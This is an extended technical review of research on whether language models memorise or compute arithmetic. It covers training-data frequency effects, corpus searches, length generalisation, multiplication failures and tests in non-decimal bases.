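With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. The gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent numbers was 77.6 percentage points, so it must have got at least 77.6% right on the most frequent and at most 22.4% on the least frequent. On addition it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps rose to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first number occurs within a few words of the correct answer.

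For example, 24 appears more often than 23 in the Pile, GPT-J's training text, and GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. A model that had properly learned multiplication should do about equally well on both. Lack of exposure to 23 can't explain the gap, because even the rarer numbers in the experiment appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

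Razeghi and colleagues used these results to criticise OpenAI's spot check. OpenAI had looked for whole problems and found few, but accuracy varied with the frequency of a single number. They recommended checking how a model's accuracy depends on the training text before claiming that it can reason. They also wrote that they were not making a causal claim and that there might be confounders.

### Does frequency cause the gap?

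Small numbers are an obvious confounder. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text. Among the numbers below 100, the most frequent tenth probably consists largely of single digits and perhaps 10. These are also the easiest to multiply by. Multiplying by 1 just copies the other number, and multiplying by 10 adds a zero. 7 × 38 takes two single-digit multiplications, while 97 × 38 takes four. A model that could manage only the easier products would show a very large accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers even if frequency had no effect.

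Some later work has the same problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a set of word problems, measures the "large-number effect" by adding up the logarithms of the numbers in each question. According to the paper, this measure reflects both the splitting of long numbers into tokens and their rarity in training data, so it can't separate the two.

Comparing 24 with 23 rules out size as an explanation, since the numbers are neighbours, but their different factors could still matter. Every multiple of 24 is even, so it can end in only five digits, whereas a multiple of 23 can end in any of ten. A model can also multiply a number by 24 by multiplying it by 12 and doubling the result, and twelve times tables are common in school materials. It can't split 23 this way because 23 is prime. A better test would compare numbers that are alike in size and factors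 but differ in frequency, such as two neighbouring primes.

Other results of Razeghi and colleagues suggest that frequency matters less when the calculation is easy. The addition and multiplication problems used the same first numbers, and so the same frequencies, but the gap was more than four times as large for multiplication. Part of the difference may arise because GPT-J got most additions right, which left less room for a gap. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the model also converted decades to years, which means appending a zero, with 100% accuracy and no gap. When it converted years to months, which means multiplying by 12, its accuracy was 56.7% and the gap was 58.7 points.

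To show that frequency causes the gap, researchers would have to change the training text and keep the problems the same. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a crude version of this experiment. The researchers removed text containing numbers from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and trained a language model on what was left. That model predicted arithmetic problems far less well than one trained with the numbers left in. This shows that exposure to numbers matters, but not that seeing 24 more often than 23 makes a model better at multiplying by 24.

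There is better evidence that frequency influences a model's mistakes. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted digits in the 22.4-terabyte corpus behind OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. The counts roughly followed Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. They then built a test in which each digit makes up a tenth of the digits in the correct answers. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits that Mistral-7B produced, while 8 and 9 were scarce. The bias was stronger among the first wrong digits of incorrect answers, as would be expected if the model falls back on common digits when its calculation fails.

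Shao and colleagues also disabled a small set of neurons that strongly favour particular digits, which reduced the bias and corrected some answers. This is good evidence that those neurons contribute to the errors. The evidence linking the neurons to the corpus is weaker, because the models tested belong to the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, while the digit counts come from OLMo's corpus. The argument assumes that digit frequencies are similar across all web text, which is plausible.

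### Following the gap through training

GPT-J gives only a single picture, taken at the end of training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public data in the same order, and saved each one at 154 points along the way. They repeated the multiplication test on a selection of these saved models, counting only the text that each had seen so far. With four solved examples in the prompt, the performance gaps in percentage points were:

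| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a link between frequency and accuracy that earlier versions lack. The multiplication figures look more gradual, since the gap for the largest model had already reached 29 points at 39,000 steps and 47 points at 65,000.

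The small models have small gaps because they get nearly every product wrong, which leaves little room for a gap however much they depend on frequency. The gap can only grow once a model gets some products right, and the first ones it gets right are likely to involve numbers that are both common and easy. Pythia rules out differences in training data and design as the reason one model has a larger gap than another, but differences between the numbers themselves could still explain the gap.

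The same suite could have supported a direct test. In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues restarted training from a point shortly before the end, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and measured the effect on gender bias. They didn't run a similar experiment with numbers, for example by adding text that contains 23.

A gap of this kind should close again as a model masters the remaining problems, and newer models suggest that it does, at least for addition. *Modular Arithmetic* reports that OLMo 2 7B, which is only slightly larger than GPT-J, got 99% of a set of simple additions right. Even if all its errors fell on the rarest tenth of the numbers, the gap could be at most about 10 points. So a number's frequency may affect when a model learns to handle it more than whether it ever does. If so, a large gap shows that a model is still learning a skill,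 but is weak evidence of what the finished skill will be like.

### Searches of open corpora

Outsiders can repeat OpenAI's check on the much newer Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. He then searched for 98 different sums of each length in 2,581,998 public records from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. He found 76 of the two-digit sums, one four-digit sum and no six-digit sums. The four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000, which, like 12345678 + 87654321, people have a reason to write down.

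The final version of the model got 100% of the two-digit problems right, 82% of the four-digit ones and 70% of the six-digit ones. These figures are averages over groups of problems with carries of different lengths, and they exclude replies that reached the length limit. Much like GPT-3, the model answered most of the longer sums correctly even though the search found almost none of them. For two-digit sums, the search can't show whether the model memorised the answers or calculated them, because most of the answers were in the training text.

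Dalton did not search the pretraining data, which are thousands of times larger. They probably also contain more arithmetic than ordinary web text, since Olmo 3's developers added a 100-billion-token stage with a substantial amount of mathematics and programming tasks. The counting argument makes it very unlikely that a random six-digit sum is in the pretraining data, unless a large share of the text consists of such sums. The argument is weaker for four-digit sums, because a file with all 81 million of them would take up less than 1% of the added stage.

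*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a reply from OLMo 2 with the model's full training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, and finds word-for-word matches in a few seconds. It is fast because the developers sorted every position where a match could begin in advance, by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One entire step of its answer, which calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data.

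This match covers only part of a solution, so OpenAI's search for whole questions would have missed it. A model can build a new solution from steps that all appear in its training text, just as it can answer a long expression in MATH 401 by working through easy ones. But the system finds only exact wording, so it would miss the same calculation in another notation. The developers also warn against assuming that a matching document caused the reply. The model might have written the same step without that document in its training text.

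Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure causes more directly. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining data. They estimated each document's influence on a reply, meaning how much the reply's probability would change if the document had counted for slightly more in training. The replies were to factual questions and simple mathematics problems, including 20 two-step problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 that they gave only to the smaller model.

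The researchers searched for answers in many wordings, including "minus" and "times" written out, and used a larger model to look for any they had missed. They also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions, but to only two of the mathematics questions. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the result of at least one step appeared in the sample outside the top 500. The training data therefore included steps like 7 − 4 = 3, but the documents containing them seemed to have little influence on the replies.

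Many of the documents that did influence the models' answers showed similar arithmetic on other numbers. A document that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence answers to others that needed the same procedure. We would expect this if the models had learned a method from many examples, and it weakens the assumption that a model must have memorised an easy sum if the answer is in its training text.

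Ruis and colleagues discuss the limits of their evidence. Their sample was a small part of the pretraining data, so the documents that mattered most could have been rare ones outside it. They think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, because the sample contained many of the answers. They also left out the examples used to fine-tune the models after pretraining. Dalton found 76 of 98 two-digit sums in data of this kind for Olmo 3.

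## Models trained on a known set of sums

A search can show that a particular sum is missing from a model's training text, but counting the similar sums in that text is much harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training sums themselves. For example, they can use a program to write a million additions of numbers with up to 16 digits and train a model on them. They then test the model on new sums of the same lengths (unseen items) and on longer sums (out-of-range items).

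Many of these experiments fine-tune a model that has already learned from a large body of text, so the researchers control only part of its training. According to *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, pretrained models needed about a tenth as many examples to master 60-digit addition as models trained from scratch. Still, ordinary text must contain very few 60-digit additions, so such sums are almost certainly out of range for a model fine-tuned on shorter ones.

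### Longer sums than any in training

The same paper reports an early test of this kind on four sizes of Google's T5 language model. The researchers wrote a power of ten after every digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". They trained some copies of each model on numbers of up to 60 digits and others on numbers of up to 50. They then tested every copy the same way, on sets in which about 90% of the numbers had 60 digits.

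| Parameters | Addition, trained to 60 digits | Addition, trained to 50 digits | Subtraction, trained to 50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 220 million | 100% | 86.2% | 64.1% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% | 37.3% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The test sums in the two addition columns are equally long and take the same amount of work, so the differences between the columns must come from the training. In MATH 401, by contrast, the rarer questions usually also took more work.

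In their introduction, the researchers conclude that models "cannot extrapolate", whatever their size. The 98.8% in the last row seems to conflict with that. Stronger evidence for their conclusion comes from shorter training ranges. When the three larger models were trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, they all scored zero on 20-digit numbers. Perhaps a model is more likely to learn that length can vary when it trains on 49 different lengths than when it trains on 14.

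Results outside the range were also erratic. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits scored anywhere from 20% to 50% on 60-digit numbers during training. Changing the random seed used to generate the training sums moved scores outside the range by 20 to 40 percentage points, so the dip at 770 million parameters in the table may be chance. Increasing the training set from 100,000 examples to 10 million made no difference. Accuracy outside the range eventually began to fall, while accuracy within it always reached 100%, so models with the same accuracy on the sums they trained for can perform very differently on longer ones.

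One wrong answer suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of digit places. A model trained on up to 30 digits began its answer to a 60-digit sum with the correct place labels, from 10e60 down to 10e38. It then skipped ten digits to 10e27, which is inside its training range, and continued correctly to the end. Writing the last digit first makes carrying easier, but it made such problems worse. The 220-million-parameter model's accuracy on out-of-range addition fell from 86.2% to zero when it wrote answers in this order.

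In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Pythia models that they fine-tuned on numbers of up to ten digits. A model with one token per digit gave 8318686351 as the answer to 83186863480 + 3. It ignored the eleventh digit and added 3 to the number formed by the first ten. For 39682995318 + 2 it answered 3968299534, which is 3968299531 + 2 + 1. The extra 1 looks like the carry from 8 + 2, so the model apparently used the eleventh digit to work out the carry but left that digit out of the answer.

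They also trained a version with three-digit tokens on numbers of the same lengths. It got 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had up to eight. Ten-digit and 11-digit numbers both take four tokens in this format, and accuracy fell to zero once a number needed a fifth. The limit was thus on the number of tokens, so a sum can be out of range for one model and in range for another trained on the same numbers.

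The drop is sometimes more gradual. *Goat* trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about a million arithmetic examples, including sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. The model got 97.6% of new 16-digit additions right, and its accuracy declined gradually from 17 digits on.

### Partial matches in long multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of up to three digits by three and four digits by two. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of these sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

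The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on fully worked long multiplications of up to three digits by two, after which larger products should have required only repeating familiar steps. The model was again nearly perfect within that range but failed entirely beyond it. They also trained on the answer-only examples far past the point where in-range accuracy levelled off, because some small models suddenly learn a general rule late in training (called grokking). After 60 passes, which cost $50,000, accuracy on larger products had not improved.

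Their explanation is that the model matches parts of a new problem to parts of its training examples. They draw a long multiplication as a graph that links each intermediate result to the numbers that produced it. In 347 × 28, for example, a person first calculates 8 × 7 = 56, writes 6 and carries 5, then calculates 8 × 4 + 5 = 37. The 37 depends only on the 8, the 4 and the 7, so the same piece of graph occurs in 547 × 38. Later results depend on more digits, so the pieces that lead to them recur less often. When the researchers counted how often pieces of each size occurred in the training data, the counts were much higher for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong.

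This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted pieces that the model had written, and because the training data contain no mistakes, a piece with a mistake can't match anything in them. Wrong answers would therefore have lower counts even if matching played no role in producing the right ones. Any sound method also involves matching small pieces. For example, a child who multiplies correctly reuses the same times tables. The failure on larger products is better evidence. The model had practised every single-digit step that those products need, so it lacked the ability to combine the steps in a longer calculation.

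Dziri and colleagues also explain why wrong products are often partly right. They measure how much a set of input digits $X$ reveals about an output digit $Y$ by

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains once $X$ is known. The last digits of the two numbers settle the last digit of the product, which gives a value of 1. The first digits of the two numbers give 0.79 for the first digit of the product. But the last digits give only 0.10 for the tens digit. A model can learn the easy dependencies and get both ends of a product right without doing the full calculation, as ChatGPT did with 71786 × 21638.

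A correct answer may not come from the right procedure. Products of four-digit and two-digit numbers were outside the training range of the GPT-3 model trained on worked examples. When its final answer to such a product was correct, its working still contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized these products during pretraining. It may also have produced some answers without relying on the steps it wrote.

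### Holding out a block of pairs

Maltoni and Ferrara kept the length of the numbers fixed and varied which pairs were missing from training. They used the numbers from 0 to 127, each written as seven binary digits, or bits, which gives 16,384 ordered pairs. They trained a small model from scratch on three quarters of the pairs and tested it on the remaining 4,096.

They chose the held-out pairs in three ways. First, they picked pairs at random. Second, they took the 4,096 pairs whose bits were most like those of one chosen pair, 1010101 and 0101010, so the held-out pairs looked alike as strings. Third, they took every pair in which both numbers were between 32 and 95. These pairs form a square in the middle of the grid of all pairs.

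| Held-out pairs | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 98.9% |
| Similar as strings | 100% | 97.5% |
| Close in value | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Removing pairs that looked alike from the training data barely affected accuracy, while removing pairs that were close in value lowered it by five or six percentage points. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that the model converts the bits into an internal representation of the numbers' values, interpolates between values, and converts the result back into bits. Pairs that look alike as strings are scattered across the range of values, so the model still has training examples near each one that was removed. Removing pairs from the middle block leaves a gap in that range with no examples nearby.

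Even the hole is inside the convex hull of the training pairs, so answering the sums in it counts as interpolation by the standard definition. The model got most of those sums right, so it can interpolate across a gap 64 numbers wide in each direction.

However, the numbers from 32 to 95 are also exactly those that begin with 01 or 10 in binary. Holding out the middle block therefore removes from training four of the sixteen possible combinations of the two numbers' first two bits. Holding out similar strings removes none of these combinations, because each one still occurs alongside other bits. So a model that pieced its answers together from short patterns of bits would also do well on the similar strings and worse on the middle block. The experiment is good evidence against interpolation between whole strings that look alike, but it doesn't show that the model works with the numbers' values.

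Some of the evidence that the model uses values comes from inside the model. For addition, sums with similar values had similar representations in the middle layers of the part that writes the answer. The pattern was less clear for multiplication.

Maltoni and Ferrara also tested how easily their model could memorise. They replaced the answers with random bit strings, so there was no rule to learn. After 1,000 passes through the data, the model had memorised 87.8% of the training answers. It had learned real addition in fewer than 50 passes. Learning to add was therefore far easier for this model than memorising, although Yuan and colleagues assumed that a model can easily memorise the arithmetic in its training text.

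### Failure on products like those in training

A model can also fail on problems within its training range. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small model from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, in the answer-only setting. When tested on other pairs of four-digit numbers, it got about 1% right. It did no better on the pairs it had trained on, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A model with twelve layers instead of two did equally badly.

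These products were hard for the model, even though they were in-domain in every ordinary sense. The training set contained only four-digit products, including some of the questions the model failed.

To see what went wrong, number the digits of the two factors from the right as $a_0, \dots, a_3$ and $b_0, \dots, b_3$. Digit $c_k$ of the product comes from a running sum $\hat{c}_k$, which adds up the relevant digit products and the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the previous place:

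$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_k}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

For 8331 × 5015 the calculation is:

| Place $k$ | Digit products | Running sum with carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
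| 4 | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 8×0 + 3×5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The written digits give 41,779,965 when read from the bottom up. The model wrote its answers in the order of the table, last digit first. It quickly learned places 0, 1 and 7, and later place 2. It never learned places 3 to 6, even after 60 passes through the training data.

Bai and colleagues then added a second training signal. They attached simple readouts to two of the model's attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens, and trained the readouts to predict the running sum at each place. The total error to minimise became

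$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the average squared error of the predicted running sums, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new signal. With this change, the two-layer model got 99% of products right, still without writing any steps.

The signal probably works because it rewards partial progress. Suppose the model includes only three of the four digit products for place 3. Its total is closer to the correct one than it was with fewer products, so the squared error falls. Ordinary training barely rewards this progress, because the last digit of an incomplete total is a poor guide to the last digit of the complete one. Bai and colleagues describe the model under ordinary training as stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change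 improves.

Another kind of training also helped the model improve after it had got stuck. The researchers began with examples that included written steps and removed a few more tokens of the steps after each pass, until only the question and answer remained. The model trained this way reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer looked up pairs of digits and stored information about their products at different positions in the text. Its second layer collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The researchers could read the running sums from this model's internal state much more accurately than from that of the model with standard training.

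The failure to memorise the training products is surprising too. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, storing 80,800 eight-digit answers takes only about 600,000 parameters, and a twelve-layer model normally has many more. Maltoni and Ferrara's model memorised random answers slowly, so training may have been too short.

Other experiments found similar failures. *Goat* reports that when a model was trained to multiply four-digit numbers by giving only the answer, its accuracy stayed at zero throughout training. After training on written steps, the model got 96.9% right. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL from scratch on 90 million products of numbers with up to four digits, using one token per digit. It failed even at multiplying three-digit numbers.

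Models can avoid such failures. GPT-3 learned three-digit products almost perfectly in the answer-only setting, and Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on multiplication after fine-tuning. But the failures show that a low score is poor evidence about what the training data contained. GPT-4 got all 25 of MATH 401's five-digit products wrong, and it could have done so even if its training text contained many such products.

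### Extending the range

Better encodings of digit positions have let models add numbers three to five times as long as those they trained on. Multiplication is harder. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the best methods for language models reach two to three times the trained length. Some of the most successful training methods don't extend the range at all. Wei cites one combination of techniques that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9%, but only at that length.

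Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, tested how well such remedies work on existing language models. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 sums up to a chosen length and tested it on sums slightly longer. They tried three remedies on addition:

- A *column decoder* replaces the model's usual way of reading and writing numbers. It receives the digits already lined up in columns and writes the answer from the right.
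- *Number features* leave the text as it is but add information about each number's value to its tokens.
- *Column labels*, in a style known as Abacus, tell the model which column each digit belongs to.

| Model | Longest training numbers | Method | In range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Plain text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
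| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
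| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Every remedy helped, but accuracy still fell steeply within four digits of the training limit. The column decoder gave almost the same out-of-range scores with GPT-2 and SmolLM, although the two models performed very differently on plain text. This suggests that the decoder was what limited out-of-range accuracy.

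An accumulation of small errors can't explain drops like these. Dziri and colleagues show that if each step of a calculation has an independent chance $\epsilon$ of going wrong, the chance that all $n$ steps are right shrinks as $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This decline is smooth, with no sudden drop past the length of the longest training sum. Llama got 94.4% of its in-range sums right with plain text. Even if those sums averaged only eight digits, the formula gives an accuracy of about 88% at 17 digits, but Llama's actual accuracy at 16 and 17 digits was 0.1%.

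Missing information about the numbers does not by itself explain the models' failure on longer sums. After plain training, a simple readout recovered the last digit of a sum from Llama's internal state only 12.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With number features, it succeeded 84.8% of the time for numbers below 1,000, but accuracy on longer sums still collapsed.

The column labels did best, although they only mark which digits belong together and, as Barman and colleagues point out, contain no information about carrying. Their 34% at 23 and 24 digits is far below the 99% at 100 digits that Patriota cites for models with the same 20-digit training limit. These results are therefore not an upper limit for language models in general, since a different setup can extend the range much further.

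The researchers tried three more remedies on another task, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They put the rule in the prompt, trained a model to write its verdict after each number, and changed the formula attention uses to weigh earlier tokens. Stating the rule helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on short and medium lists, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones. With written verdicts, accuracy held further past the training limit but still dropped. The researchers take these results as support for a philosophical argument that no finite set of examples can determine a rule.

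Networks that aren't language models can extrapolate much further. Wei trained a tiny network with 321 parameters to multiply binary numbers on a grid. Each cell starts with the product of one bit from each number. At every step, values move diagonally towards the first column, where the network adds them up and passes on carries. The network applies the same rule to every cell, using only that cell and its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it got every test product right, up to 4,096 bits, or 683 times the longest training length. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it.

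Although the numbers in this test were far outside the training range, the individual steps were familiar. Wei's rules imply that no cell holds a value above 3, however long the numbers are, so the network processes much the same local situations at 4,096 bits as at six. Wei also supplied the grid and, during training, the correct result of every step, whereas a language model that learns from questions and answers has to find such a procedure itself.

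## Problems that are new without being bigger

A longer sum is less familiar to a model and also takes more work, so a wrong answer has two possible causes. Researchers who control the training data can separate them by giving the same long sums to models trained on sums of different lengths. Nobody outside the company that trained a closed model can do this with it. But researchers can test any model by keeping the problem the same size and changing the number base, the symbols or the wording. The amount of work then stays nearly constant, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from unfamiliarity.

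### One sum in two bases

In base nine, each place is worth nine times the place to its right, and the digits stop at 8. The column method works in any base $B$. If a column and its incoming carry add up to $s_i$, the digit to write and the next carry are

$$d_i = s_i \bmod B, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_i}{B} \right\rfloor.$$

For 58 + 26:

| Step | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
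| Add the right column | 8 + 6 is fourteen | 8 + 6 is fourteen |
| Split the total | One ten and 4 left over | One nine and 5 left over |
| Write and carry | Write 4, carry 1 | Write 5, carry 1 |
| Add the left column | 5 + 2 + 1 is eight | 5 + 2 + 1 is eight |
| Answer | 84 | 85 |

As a check, 58 and 26 in base nine are 53 and 24 in base ten. These add up to 77, and 85 in base nine is 8 × 9 + 5 = 77.

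Many of the column results are familiar too. Of the 162 ways to combine two base-nine digits and a carry, 81 give the same result as in base ten. In another 64, only the written digit changes, going up by one. The carry changes only in the remaining 17, where the column adds up to exactly nine. A model that adds in columns therefore needs only a small correction to its method. But a model may instead convert both numbers to base ten, add them and convert the answer back, as in the check above, and that is considerably more work.

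### Five bases in 2023

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave four closed models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. They ran the sums with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step", which encourages a chain of thought. For bases other than ten, they kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-ten answers, so a model that ignored the base would score zero.

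They also checked whether each model understood the base by asking which number comes next. In base nine, for example, 20 comes after 18. Half of the 200 questions in each base were about numbers ending in the highest digit, where adding one causes a carry, and the other half were about numbers ending in zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
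|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sums, plain prompt | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | Sums, step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 | Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sums, plain prompt | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sums, step by step | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Next number | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
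| Claude 1.3 | Sums, plain prompt | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude 1.3 | Sums, step by step | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Claude 1.3 | Next number | 64.5 | 47.5 | 100 | 41.0 | 77.5 |
| PaLM-2 | Sums, plain prompt | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-2 | Sums, step by step | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| PaLM-2 | Next number | 51.5 | 53.5 | 100 | 72.0 | 93.5 |

A model that ignored the base would still get half of the next-number questions right in bases eight and nine, because some answers are the same as in base ten (31 follows 30 in all three). Claude and PaLM-2 scored about half in base nine, so they may have ignored the base too. The models that passed this check provide better evidence. GPT-4 found the next number in base nine 90% of the time but got at most 39% of the sums right. In base eight, GPT-3.5 got 96.5% of the next-number questions right but at most 12.6%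 of the sums.

Unfamiliarity is the more likely reason that GPT-4 did worse in base nine than in base ten, and it is the one Wu and colleagues give. Programmers use bases eight and sixteen, while hardly anyone uses nine or eleven. Base nine could also be slightly harder because its answers have more digits on average, as Wu and colleagues point out. Their filter also left only base-nine sums with a carry, whereas about a quarter of two-digit sums in base ten have none. But base eight shares both disadvantages, and GPT-4 did much better in base eight than in base nine.

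They also tested GPT-4 on longer numbers, with step-by-step prompts. From two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base ten and from 39% to 15% in base nine. They take the slower decline in base ten as a sign of memorisation, because memorised answers don't get harder as the calculation gets longer. That inference is weak. If every column had the same independent chance of going wrong, doubling the number of columns would square the accuracy, and 39% squared is 15%. A higher error rate per column is enough to produce the steeper fall in base nine. (Bases eleven and sixteen fell further than this, to about 9% each.)

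One worked example in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base eight from 60% to 97%, and sixteen examples raised it in base nine from 39% to 88%. Prompting could therefore close most of the original gap. The gains slowed as examples were added, and Wu and colleagues thought that more examples alone were unlikely to close the rest.

### Later tests in other bases

These scores describe models from early 2023, and later models have done better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on number puzzles in other bases. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every one, even when random tokens replaced the letters used as symbols. But the study gives only a pass or fail for each base, so it could not have detected small differences between them.

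Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, can still revert to base ten. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) reused Wu and colleagues' prompt in base seven to test small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger ones. By default, these models mostly wrote short, direct solutions. When the researchers forced the chain of thought to begin with a word like "Okay", the models wrote longer solutions with more checking, and accuracy rose by up to 60%.

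One example is 66 + 50 in base seven, which is 146. The model correctly worked out that the left column comes to eleven, which leaves 4 and a carry of 1. It then answered 116, which is correct in base ten. The more practised answer seems to have displaced the one the model had just worked out, though this may be a coincidence. When its reply began with "Okay", the same model converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, added them to get 83, and converted that back to 146. It then did the sum again in columns and got the same answer.

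A single attempt can also understate what a model can do. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem in bases seven and ten, with numbers of one to ten digits. All the models solved every base-ten addition at least once. In base seven, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 8% of three-digit additions right on its first attempt but solved 98% within 32 attempts.

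Guessing can't explain the 98%, since there are nearly 600 possible answers. If the model had an independent 8% chance of being right on each attempt, it would solve about 93% of the problems within 32 attempts, close to the actual figure. It therefore seems to have occasionally applied a correct method to nearly every problem, rather than being able to solve only some of them. The model is still unreliable, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt is right.

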